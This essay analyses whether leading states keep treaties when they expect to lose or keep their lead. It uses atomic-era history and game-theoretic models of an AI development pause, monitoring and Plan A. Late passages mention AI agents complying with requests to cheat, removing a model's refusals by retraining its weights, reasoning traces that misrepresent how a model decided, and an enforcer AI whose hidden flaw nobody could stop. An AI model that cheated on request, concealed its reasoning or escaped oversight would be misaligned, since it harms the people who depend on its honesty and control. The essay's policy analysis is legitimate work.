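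A leader that controls a rival's supplies can therefore overestimate how much the controls achieve. American officials who rely on chip restrictions to hold China back could make the same mistake. They could also overestimate China's progress. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, when it had decided not to build many of them yet.

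### An offer to give up the monopoly

In September 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made the clearest argument for using the monopoly to improve relations. He told Truman that the Soviets would probably have the bomb in four to twenty years, and that the exact date mattered less than whether they were willing partners by then. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the United States negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". His reasoning was almost exactly that of a leader that keeps its agreements because it expects to be overtaken.

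The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American offer to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. No country could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation.

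Stalin rejected the plan. His government and its allies would be outvoted in the United Nations, and he would have no veto to protect himself. He would also have to open his country to inspectors and stop his own programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the agreement then collapsed, only the Americans would know how to make more. The Soviet Union instead proposed banning bombs and destroying the existing ones before introducing controls, but the United States refused.

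Fearon's work on bargaining suggests another reason for the refusal, since a follower that expects to catch up can get better terms by waiting. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*) similarly argues that the two sides reached no agreement limiting their strategic weapons until the 1970s because the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits before they had caught up.

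Ferguson likens the present American lead in AI to the American atomic monopoly, but argues that China needs to negotiate now because being behind leaves it vulnerable to an American attack. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to build its own bomb. Expecting China to act differently means assuming that it is either in greater danger than the Soviet Union was or less confident of catching up.

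### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly to prevent the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb, for the reasons given in theories of preventive war. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured a first strike. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long campaigned against war, wanted to threaten the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control.

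If fear of later revenge had held the United States back, the officials who expected a short monopoly should have been the most cautious. Stimson and Groves fit this pattern. Stimson thought the monopoly might last only four years and recommended an approach to Moscow, while Groves expected twenty years and was willing to consider attacks. But Truman, who made the decisions, does not fit it. If he really believed that the Soviets would never get the bomb, he had no reason to fear their revenge, yet he still did not attack.

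The United States also had more immediate reasons for restraint. It had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 a year after that. None was kept assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

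Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in these years, or been able to gain one. These figures make that doubtful before about 1949. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The monopoly also did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

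But a small arsenal can't be the whole explanation, because American superiority was greater after the monopoly ended. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. By then the United States had more than a thousand. President Dwight Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment, but his government formally rejected preventive war the following year.

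Officials gave both moral and practical reasons for not attacking first. NSC 68, a secret government review of April 1950, rejected a preventive attack because most Americans would find it unacceptable, it would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and it would be hard to create a decent international order afterwards. The first reason may have been practical as well as moral, since a democratic government that starts a huge war needs its citizens to fight it.

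Bostrom adds general reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. States rarely risk everything they have for a chance of gaining much more. Leaders also hesitate to do something irreversible and unprecedented, partly because revolutions and conquests often turn out differently from what their planners intended. Bostrom doubts that these reasons would restrain an AI system in the same position.

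The expected loss of the monopoly seems to explain Stimson's advice and some of the interest in international control, but not the decision against war, which makes the case less reassuring for AI. Ferguson admires the Truman administration's self-restraint and sees far less of it in Washington today. If much of that restraint came from having too few bombs, it would be a poor guide to how a leader would behave if its weapons were software it could copy as often as its chips allowed.

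Losing the monopoly did change American policy. It was one of the reasons for NSC 68, which called for a massive increase in military spending. The Soviets had kept their test secret to avoid provoking such a response. Burr also reports that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Soviet Union became more willing to take risks as soon as it had a bomb, years before it caught up with the United States.

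### A promise to Britain

The atomic monopoly is also a direct test of whether a leader keeps its agreements, though the victim was an ally. Britain had contributed scientists and early research to the Manhattan Project. In the 1943 Quebec Agreement, Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In 1944 they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both decided to end it.

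In August 1946, the United States unilaterally ended atomic cooperation with Britain when Truman signed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know of the promise to Britain when they passed the Act, because the wartime agreements were secret. Officials could not find the American copy of the 1944 agreement, which somebody had misfiled among naval papers.

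This is close to what a realist would predict. The United States suffered very little for breaking its word. Britain was nearly bankrupt and had just borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States, so it could not retaliate. It built its own bomb instead, tested it in 1952, and regained full cooperation in 1958.

However, ignorance mattered at least as much as calculation. The legislators didn't weigh the consequences of betraying Britain because they didn't know they were doing so. An agreement about secret AI projects could fail in the same way, particularly if it depended on officials who had since left office.

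### Making rules to outlast one's power

The political scientist John Ikenberry makes the most ambitious claim that leaders plan for their own decline. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a state that emerges from a major war much stronger than the others can dominate them, withdraw, or use its temporary strength to set up institutions that will keep serving its interests when it is weaker.

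In this bargain, weaker states accept rules that favour the leader, and the leader limits how it uses its power so that weaker states need not fear being dominated or abandoned. The leader gives up some immediate gains for an order that others obey more willingly, which requires less coercion and is hard to replace later. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making this bargain because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them.

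His best example is the settlement after 1945, when the United States produced nearly half of the world's output. It helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, a trade agreement and then the NATO alliance, rather than simply dictating terms to its allies. Some of these preserved American influence. The United States still has enough votes in the IMF to block its most important decisions, although its share of world output has fallen to about a quarter.

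The founders of an institution that later proved useful may not have been thinking about decline. George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote in 1948 that the United States had about half of the world's wealth but only 6.3 percent of its people, and that its task was to maintain this disparity. He was writing mainly about Asia, but a government that expects to keep its position has less need to bargain over how it will be treated after losing it.

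In a long criticism of the book published in 2001, Randall Schweller, another political scientist, argued that Ikenberry credits institutions with what the Soviet threat did. The United States needed strong and willing allies against Stalin, so it had an immediate reason to treat them well. Schweller also doubted that institutions can restrain a state much more powerful than the other members, because nobody can make it obey.

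Some of the history supports Schweller. NATO, which tied the United States most closely to Europe, was founded in 1949, after the Cold War had begun. The United States kept its promise to exchange dollars for gold, one of the central promises of the postwar monetary system, while it was easy to keep. In 1971, President Nixon ended the exchange without consulting the countries that relied on it.

NATO's history after the Soviet collapse supports Ikenberry's argument. The alliance survived, and several countries that the Soviets had dominated asked to join it. If only a common enemy had held NATO together, it should have weakened quickly. But expanding an alliance is not a great sacrifice for its most powerful member. A better test is whether the leader keeps rules that stop it from doing something it wants to do.

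### The Moon before anyone had reached it

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the nearest historical equivalent to the treaty between Country A and Country B. It bars governments from claiming the Moon or any other part of outer space as territory. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while both were trying to land people on the Moon, and neither could be sure of getting there first.

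The timing of the treaty proposals suggests hedging. A Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon in February 1966. President Johnson called for a treaty in May, and both governments submitted drafts in June, two weeks after an American probe also landed. A country that might lose the race to the Moon has good reason to agree beforehand that the winner gains no right to territory there.

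Johnson did not make this argument in public. He said the treaty would prevent political conflicts and keep the Moon open to the astronauts of every nation. In the negotiations, the United States wanted each country to be free to visit the others' stations on the Moon, and the final text allows visits on a reciprocal basis with advance notice. Such a right is worth most to a country that fears what a rival might build there. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted one power's tracking stations to offer the same facilities to others. It had fewer foreign stations than the United States, so it was trying to reduce an existing disadvantage. These positions suggest that each side worried about the other's success, but they do not prove that fear of losing was the main reason for the treaty.

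The Americans won the race to the Moon in July 1969 and kept the treaty. Congress passed a law declaring that the flag on the Moon was a symbol of national pride, not a claim to territory. The Americans gave up almost nothing by keeping the treaty, because nobody could make money from the Moon and the Soviet Union could still retaliate on Earth. Oye would call this harmony, since they had no strong wish to do what the treaty forbade.

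The leader interpreted the treaty more narrowly once mining in space seemed more practical. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own whatever they extract from asteroids or the Moon, but states that the United States isn't claiming territory by allowing this. That may be a correct reading of the treaty, which doesn't mention mining, and other countries have since passed similar laws. But under that reading, Country A could take most of the asteroids' metal without ever admitting that it had broken its word. A treaty for a valuable resource would have to specify who may use the resource as well as who may own it.

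### Leaving a treaty when the rival was weak

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, when their nuclear forces were roughly equal. It allowed each side only a few defences against long-range missiles, so that both would remain vulnerable to retaliation. The treaty is a possible model for limiting how fast two AI powers grow.

In the 1980s, President Reagan's plan for missile defence threatened the treaty and became the main obstacle to deep cuts in nuclear weapons. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, he offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union so that both countries would be safe. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not believe him and said that the Americans would not even share their milking machines. This was a commitment problem whether or not Reagan meant the offer.

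The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty remained in force for a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave, as the treaty allowed, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia's economy was then about 3 percent of the size of America's at market exchange rates, and Russia was struggling to maintain its ageing missiles. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The two presidents signed a new treaty reducing their countries' nuclear weapons before the withdrawal took effect.

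This looks like a leader abandoning a restriction once its rival could no longer punish it for doing so. But Bush said the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea, which had never been parties to the treaty. Many Republicans had also wanted to leave the treaty for years. These explanations are compatible, because North Korea's missiles gave the United States a reason to want defences, and Russia's weakness meant that building them carried little risk.

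The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, an earlier agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. But Putin did not present new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences until 2018, when he said that Russia had developed them because the United States had left the treaty. That was sixteen years after the withdrawal and nine years after Bush left office. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss sixteen years away counts for less than a fifth of the same loss today.

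Bush also withdrew legally instead of cheating, which probably damaged America's reputation less. A withdrawal clause lets a leader wait until its rival is weak and then leave without violating the treaty. If B wants A to stay in a treaty throughout A's lead, B should be wary of a clause that lets A leave on six months' notice.

### Leaders that did attack

A different choice of cases would be less encouraging. Israel, which had the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 to stop the two countries from acquiring their own. Neither could retaliate strongly enough to deter it. The United States discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but then let China carry out its first test. Historians can explain each decision afterwards, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of expecting to lose a lead from the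 effects of domestic politics, military strength and leaders' characters.

The American monopoly also differed from the AI lead that most worries people, because atomic bombs could not help design better ones, so having them first did little to speed up further research. None of these leaders had the self-reinforcing advantage that Sytsma's model for RAND describes. Truman's analysts disagreed about whether the Soviets would catch up in four years or eight, while Country A's analysts might tell their government that B would fall further behind every year. No government in these earlier cases received such advice from people with good evidence for it.

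## How long can an agreement to pause AI hold while the follower's capacity grows?

Suppose that Countries A and B agree to stop improving their most capable AI for a few years while researchers work out how to make it safe. If A expects to lose its lead, it has good reason to sign, because a joint pause would keep the gap between them from closing. But the agreement is also riskier for A if B can catch up quickly, because A would have less time to discover that B was secretly continuing and respond before B drew level. The **response window** is the time a party has to detect a violation and respond before the violation succeeds.

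Gan built the catch-up model described earlier to find out how long such a pause could last. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a race at full speed has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader alone paused for 12 months to do safety research, the risk would fall to 29 percent, but by then the follower would have caught up. A joint pause could last longer, and 24 months would lower the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing the technology also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it does not, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

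### What each side stands to gain

Gan treats the pause as a game in which each country either pauses or advances.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5 each | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| A advances | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | 1.0 each |

To get these values, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to a country and that sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. Each country gets half of that control unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, while pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth

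0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

and an unanswered breakout is worth

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries advance and get 1.0.

Inspections help only if the victim would act on what they reveal. Suppose inspectors catch B breaking the pause in time. A can restart its own programme, which leads to a race worth 1.0 to A, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. Since A would rather restart, B has to take A's threat to do so seriously.

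### How much monitoring is enough?

Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The chance that they miss the programme for the whole window is e^(−mw). B gets 3.2 if they miss it and 1.0 if they don't, so cheating is no better than complying when

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms then gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

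m ≥ 0.383 / w

There is also a limit on what the countries will pay. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each of them 27m. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than that, and

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterring cheating means giving up more than the agreement is worth.

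At the start of the pause, the follower, B, needs 12 months to catch up, so the monthly rate at which inspectors detect a secret programme, m, must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a programme and would catch only 32 percent of breakouts before B catches up. This is enough to deter B because it loses 1.5 if they catch it in that time and gains only 0.7 if they don't.

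But if A has misjudged B's motives, a breakout has a 68 percent chance of success. Spending more wouldn't make A much safer, because inspectors would miss slightly more than half of breakouts even if both countries spent the most they were willing to.

### Why time runs out

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the visible gap stays the same. But both countries keep building data centres. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research about once a year at a given level of AI. If B starts a secret programme in the second year instead of the first, it has the same gap to close but more chips.

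The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. The simpler catch-up formula given earlier produces similar figures, 8.2 and 5.1 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
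| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter B after that, but neither country would find it worthwhile.

In Powell's models of preventive war, states can see power shifting. But during a pause, a government that watched only the gap in AI ability would think it had as much time as ever. Fixed inspection rules would also go out of date. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

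The deadline matters only for a long pause, because B must catch up before A restarts on schedule. Starting at month 18.9, B would need 6.89 months to catch up, so A would restart first if the pause were due to end before about month 26. On these numbers, a pause of one or two years could last its full term, but a three-year pause would be vulnerable from month 18.9 to month 31.8. Extending a two-year pause for another two years would not restore the lost time, since the chips built in the meantime would still exist.

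### What would move the deadline

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time, for a planned pause of three years.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
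| The follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from copying, instead of 81 percent | 2.5 |
| The follower keeps pace without copying | Never starts |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |

Halving the cost of monitoring in effect lets the pause last its full term, because a breakout begun after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before the scheduled restart.

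Safety research helps by making restraint more valuable. If the treaty requires B to do as much safety research as A, a three-year pause becomes about a third less risky in Gan's simulation. In the game, the same reduction would cut the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent. Each country would then gain less by cheating and would spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months would be enough.

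A follower that copies less is harder to make an agreement with. Copying becomes less useful as the follower closes in on a paused leader, while the follower's own research speeds up with every new chip. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month lag in 4.4 months.

If the two countries' AI is equally good, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. How long cooperation can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is equal to 12 months' progress at full speed, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't start.

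A large lead can weaken an agreement, as the last row shows. Gan assumes that if A would probably win most of the control in a race, it also gets most of the control under the agreement. B then gains less from restraint and has more reason to break out. A larger lead could also give A more time to respond, but Gan calculates the two effects separately and does not estimate which would be stronger.

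### How much depends on the chosen numbers?

Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the results depend heavily on them. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the same formulas require a window of 8.9 months, and cooperation ends around month 11. But if control is worth 40, cooperation lasts beyond month 30, because countries with that much at stake would pay far more for monitoring. It is therefore uncertain whether higher stakes make the deadline earlier or later.

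The risks in the game are also lower than in Gan's own scenario, where a race is 80 percent likely to end in catastrophe. With a risk that high, A would rather keep waiting than respond to B's breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters B. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make A's threat to race credible, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. But the countries would have to get through the first six months without that deterrent. If the risk from an unrestrained race is only about 28 percent, they gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only a few days.

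All the main results assume that B always has 12 months to respond if A breaks the pause. But A's stock of chips also grows during the pause. If B's time to respond shrinks accordingly, and 12 months' worth of progress gives A a decisive lead, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The most serious difficulty is that B does not win the race by breaking out in Gan's simulation. If B cheats from the first day and A stays paused for the full 36 months, B overtakes A after a year. But B then has nobody to copy from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of A's speed. A restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because B could use it to cripple A's data centres.

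Gan omits other factors that could move the deadline earlier or later. Countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating. But Gan counts only the cost of running inspections, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can itself threaten a country's security. Even when every condition for cooperation holds, the countries may still race, since a country that expects its rival to advance will advance too.

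### RAND's version of the race

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether two countries would want to hold back in the first place. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, each country develops AGI either carefully or fast. The first to succeed gets a payoff of P and the other gets Q. If either goes fast, both lose c because of the added danger.

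When both are careful, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is careful, its chance drops to x. Going fast against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of

(0.5 − x) × (P − Q)

If this is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If it is smaller, each will stay careful as long as it expects the other to.

With invented values of 10 for P, 2 for Q and 0.25 for x, the gain from going fast is 2, so the countries race if c is 1 but can both stay careful if c is 3. If diffusion lets the loser share most of the benefits, so that Q is 8, the gain falls to 0.5 and both can stay careful even when c is 1. Diffusion makes winning matter less here, whereas in Gan's model it shortens the response window.

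Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI, while both earn something from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one policy throughout, the benefit of being careful in each round must make up for the chance that AGI arrives in that round. In the example with c equal to 1, a careful country must earn at least 0.11 more per round than if it went fast when the chance of AGI is 10 percent, and at least 1 more when the chance is 50 percent. The threat of retaliation can help, but it too works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

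Both models suggest that agreements become harder to keep as powerful AI gets closer. In RAND's model this is because less of the future is left to protect, and in Gan's because the victim of cheating has less time to respond. The RAND model can't show how a lead affects an agreement, because its two countries are identical. It also leaves out the cost of inspections, though Abraham and colleagues stress that countries can punish only the cheating they detect.

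### Plan A and its growing stock of chips

Gan presents the deadline as a test for Plan A, the course the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. The scenario's six authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

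Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that distrust each other could make such a deal. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the governments can control where new ones go. They can trace existing chips through sales records and the power that large data centres use, then move them to sites that the other side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of all chips, and that a government that cheated with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

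Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the chips everybody knows about may be the greater danger. Plan A holds back software but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, which would leave the victim far less time than the 6.89 months in Gan's example.

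Plan A also makes the two countries more alike, which in Gan's model shortens the time for a response. Developers have to publish their algorithms, and the American advantage in compute shrinks from about ten to one before the deal to less than two to one in 2040. China has a reason to accept, because an enforced tie is better than losing. The United States would accept only if it expected to lose its lead anyway or feared uncontrolled AI more than a tie.

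Plan A relies on a harsher threat than restarting the race. If either side cheated, the other would destroy its computers. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them permission to continue.

Forethought doubts that the victim of cheating would carry out a threat to destroy the cheat's data centres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Fear of retaliation, which stops each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff, would here discourage China from punishing the cheat. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and the United States would respond in kind, so both could lose most of their economies.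 Gan's condition that a response must be worth carrying out would therefore probably not be met.

As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. B would find that threat easier to believe, but a false alarm could be ruinous for both countries.

Limiting chips instead of software is probably the better remedy. If compute stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that limiting chips would have benefits, including easier enforcement. But new software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought also thinks it is probably safer to improve AI by adding compute, because developers can then use large models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought still leans towards limiting chips first,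 because governments can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter halt, also led by the United States and China. It would cap the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, and inspectors would track chips to verify compliance. A cap on training runs would not by itself stop a country from accumulating chips for a later breakout.

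Some critics think Plan A's inspections address the easier part of the problem. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Gan's limit on what each country will give up is one way to make that objection precise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no real procedures for joint decisions.

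### What governments have agreed to

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do without its rivals' cooperation.

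Later that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could help if it let governments tell an accident from a violation sooner. In Gan's example, each month the victim takes to restart its programme brings the deadline forward by about four months.

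But neither side has agreed to a pause or to inspections of its data centres. Before the September announcement, IFP had urged the US government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. That work would have to come before Gan's agreement, which depends on monitoring from its first day.

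## What could bind a leader that expects to stay ahead?

Suppose Country A expects to stay ahead of Country B forever. B will never be able to punish A, so fear of retaliation won't make A keep the space treaty. Something else has to. It could be a constraint that the two countries set up while they are still roughly equal, or A's own reasons for restraint.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

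Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that two powers have the most to gain from a deal while neither knows which will win. In its example, each power has 10 units of resources today and an even chance of being the one that gains a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. The two could instead agree to take 5,000 units each.

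Forethought assumes that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a country, so going from 1,000 units to 10,000 is worth as much as going from 1 to 10. The value of an amount is then its base-10 logarithm, which makes winning worth 4, losing worth 0, and the gamble worth 2. A guaranteed 100 units would also be worth 2, so either country should give up the gamble for any guaranteed amount above 100 units, and the equal split offers fifty times that.

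Now let p be A's chance of winning. The gamble is worth 4p to A and 4(1 − p) to B, while 5,000 units are worth about 3.70 to either. Both prefer the equal split when

4p ≤ 3.70 and 4(1 − p) ≤ 3.70

which means that p must be between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, the favourite will insist on more than half. In general, A accepts any guaranteed amount above 10^(4p) units and B any amount above 10^(4(1 − p)). Whatever remains of the 10,000 units is the gain from making a deal.

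| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The countries do not have to agree on the odds to reach a deal. If each thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, their demands still add up to less than 10,000 units. At 95 percent, each demands 6,310 units and no deal is possible.

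Forethought also shows that the gain shrinks on average over time, even when news might bring the odds closer together. Suppose A's chance is 80 percent today and will be either 70 or 90 percent next year, with equal probability. The gain is 8,409 units now. Next year it will be 9,353 if A's chance falls to 70 percent and 6,016 if it rises to 90, for an average of 7,685.

These figures make a year's delay look worse than it is, because they compare a deal with no deal. Two countries that were certain to sign next year would still have 10,000 units to divide. If they always split the gain evenly, the uncertainty about next year's terms is only as bad for them as losing about 150 units. The main danger of waiting is that one of them wins before they sign.

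All of this depends on how countries value resources. If 10,000 units were worth exactly twice as much as 5,000, the gamble at even odds would be worth as much as the equal split, and neither side would gain from a deal.

### The winner's temptation

Suppose they sign, and A then discovers it will win. Forethought accepts that A, which has 5,000 units, would have a strong selfish reason to take all 10,000.

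However, the assumption that made the deal attractive also makes the temptation to break it fairly small. Doubling its share is worth only 0.30 to A. If a failed breach would leave it with 1 unit, A gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 3.70/4, or 92.5 percent. A safeguard therefore only has to leave A with about a one-in-thirteen risk of losing nearly everything. A milder punishment has to be much more likely. If A would lose only half its share by failing, it would try whenever success was more likely than not.

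A and B could preserve such a risk by growing at the same rate, which would keep the balance of strength they had when they signed, and by answering each small violation with a small retaliation. This requires that each can observe the other's resources, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. They would need inspections and an agreed measure of strength before A pulled ahead, and A would have to slow down to B's pace.

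Fast growth makes this arrangement fragile. Suppose two countries start out equally strong, and one needs three times the other's strength to dominate it. If it can gain 10 percent a month on its rival by cheating, the rival has about eleven and a half months to notice. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent a month, the rival would have less than three. Forethought worries that a country could also amass the decisive technologies in secret.

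If A and B stayed vulnerable to each other, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, either would need a larger lead to breach an agreement successfully. An AI treaty could do the same by leaving each country a way to disable the other's data centres, as in Plan A. B would need that ability before A's lead became decisive, because A would be very unlikely to let B acquire it afterwards. But A could later build defences or move its data centres, and the United States left the missile treaty when Russia was weak. B might also use A's vulnerability to demand more than the treaty gave B.

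### AI that enforces a treaty against its owner

As with Plan A, Forethought suggests that AI systems could retaliate automatically, which would make B's threat easier to believe. The Soviet Union built a cruder system of this kind, Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. AI could also match its response to the size of the violation. But automatic retaliation would not deter A if A could destroy or block whatever B launched.

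AI can restrain a dominant leader only if the leader itself runs that AI. A could install systems that damage A if it breaks the treaty, or it could use only AI that refuses to help it do so. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey their government except where an instruction would violate a particular treaty. Before accepting a task or taking a step, such an agent would look for possible violations, find the relevant clause and compare plausible readings of it. If the text was unclear, it could consult a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate the chance that the action was a breach, and refuse if that chance was too high.

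A breach on the scale of the solar system would require many people or AI agents to carry it out. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them, and they may fear prosecution under a later government. That fear wouldn't deter ordinary AI agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. If A's ships and factories all depended on treaty-following AI, A's government might be unable to carry out the seizure.

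AI may soon be good enough at legal work for this. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock international trial for law students. Judges gave them average to superior scores, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. A more worrying problem is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. A sophisticated agent might also conclude that a treaty between states does not apply to it, though the treaty could prevent this by naming the agents it covers.

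The hardest problem is that A owns the systems. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals. A would therefore have to give up the ability to alter its own AI while B could still insist that it do so, and B would have to verify that A had no other AI. A could reasonably object that developers need to be able to correct a system that turns out to have dangerous goals. A mistake in the treaty would also be very hard to undo.

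Reliable commitments can support threats as well as promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they could enable extortion and brinkmanship. For example, A could commit its AI to attack B's satellites unless B gave up its asteroids, and then truthfully tell B that it could not call off the attack.

### An enforcer stronger than either country

A and B could instead build a joint military force, run by AI and instructed to enforce the treaty against both of them. A world police force has never been workable, partly because everyone would fight to control it. Forethought thinks AI might solve this, because two countries that designed the force together could in principle check that nobody had tampered with it.

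They would have to build the force while A still needed B's consent, and it would have to stay stronger than A as A grew. If the force's AI had a hidden flaw, no country would be strong enough to stop it.

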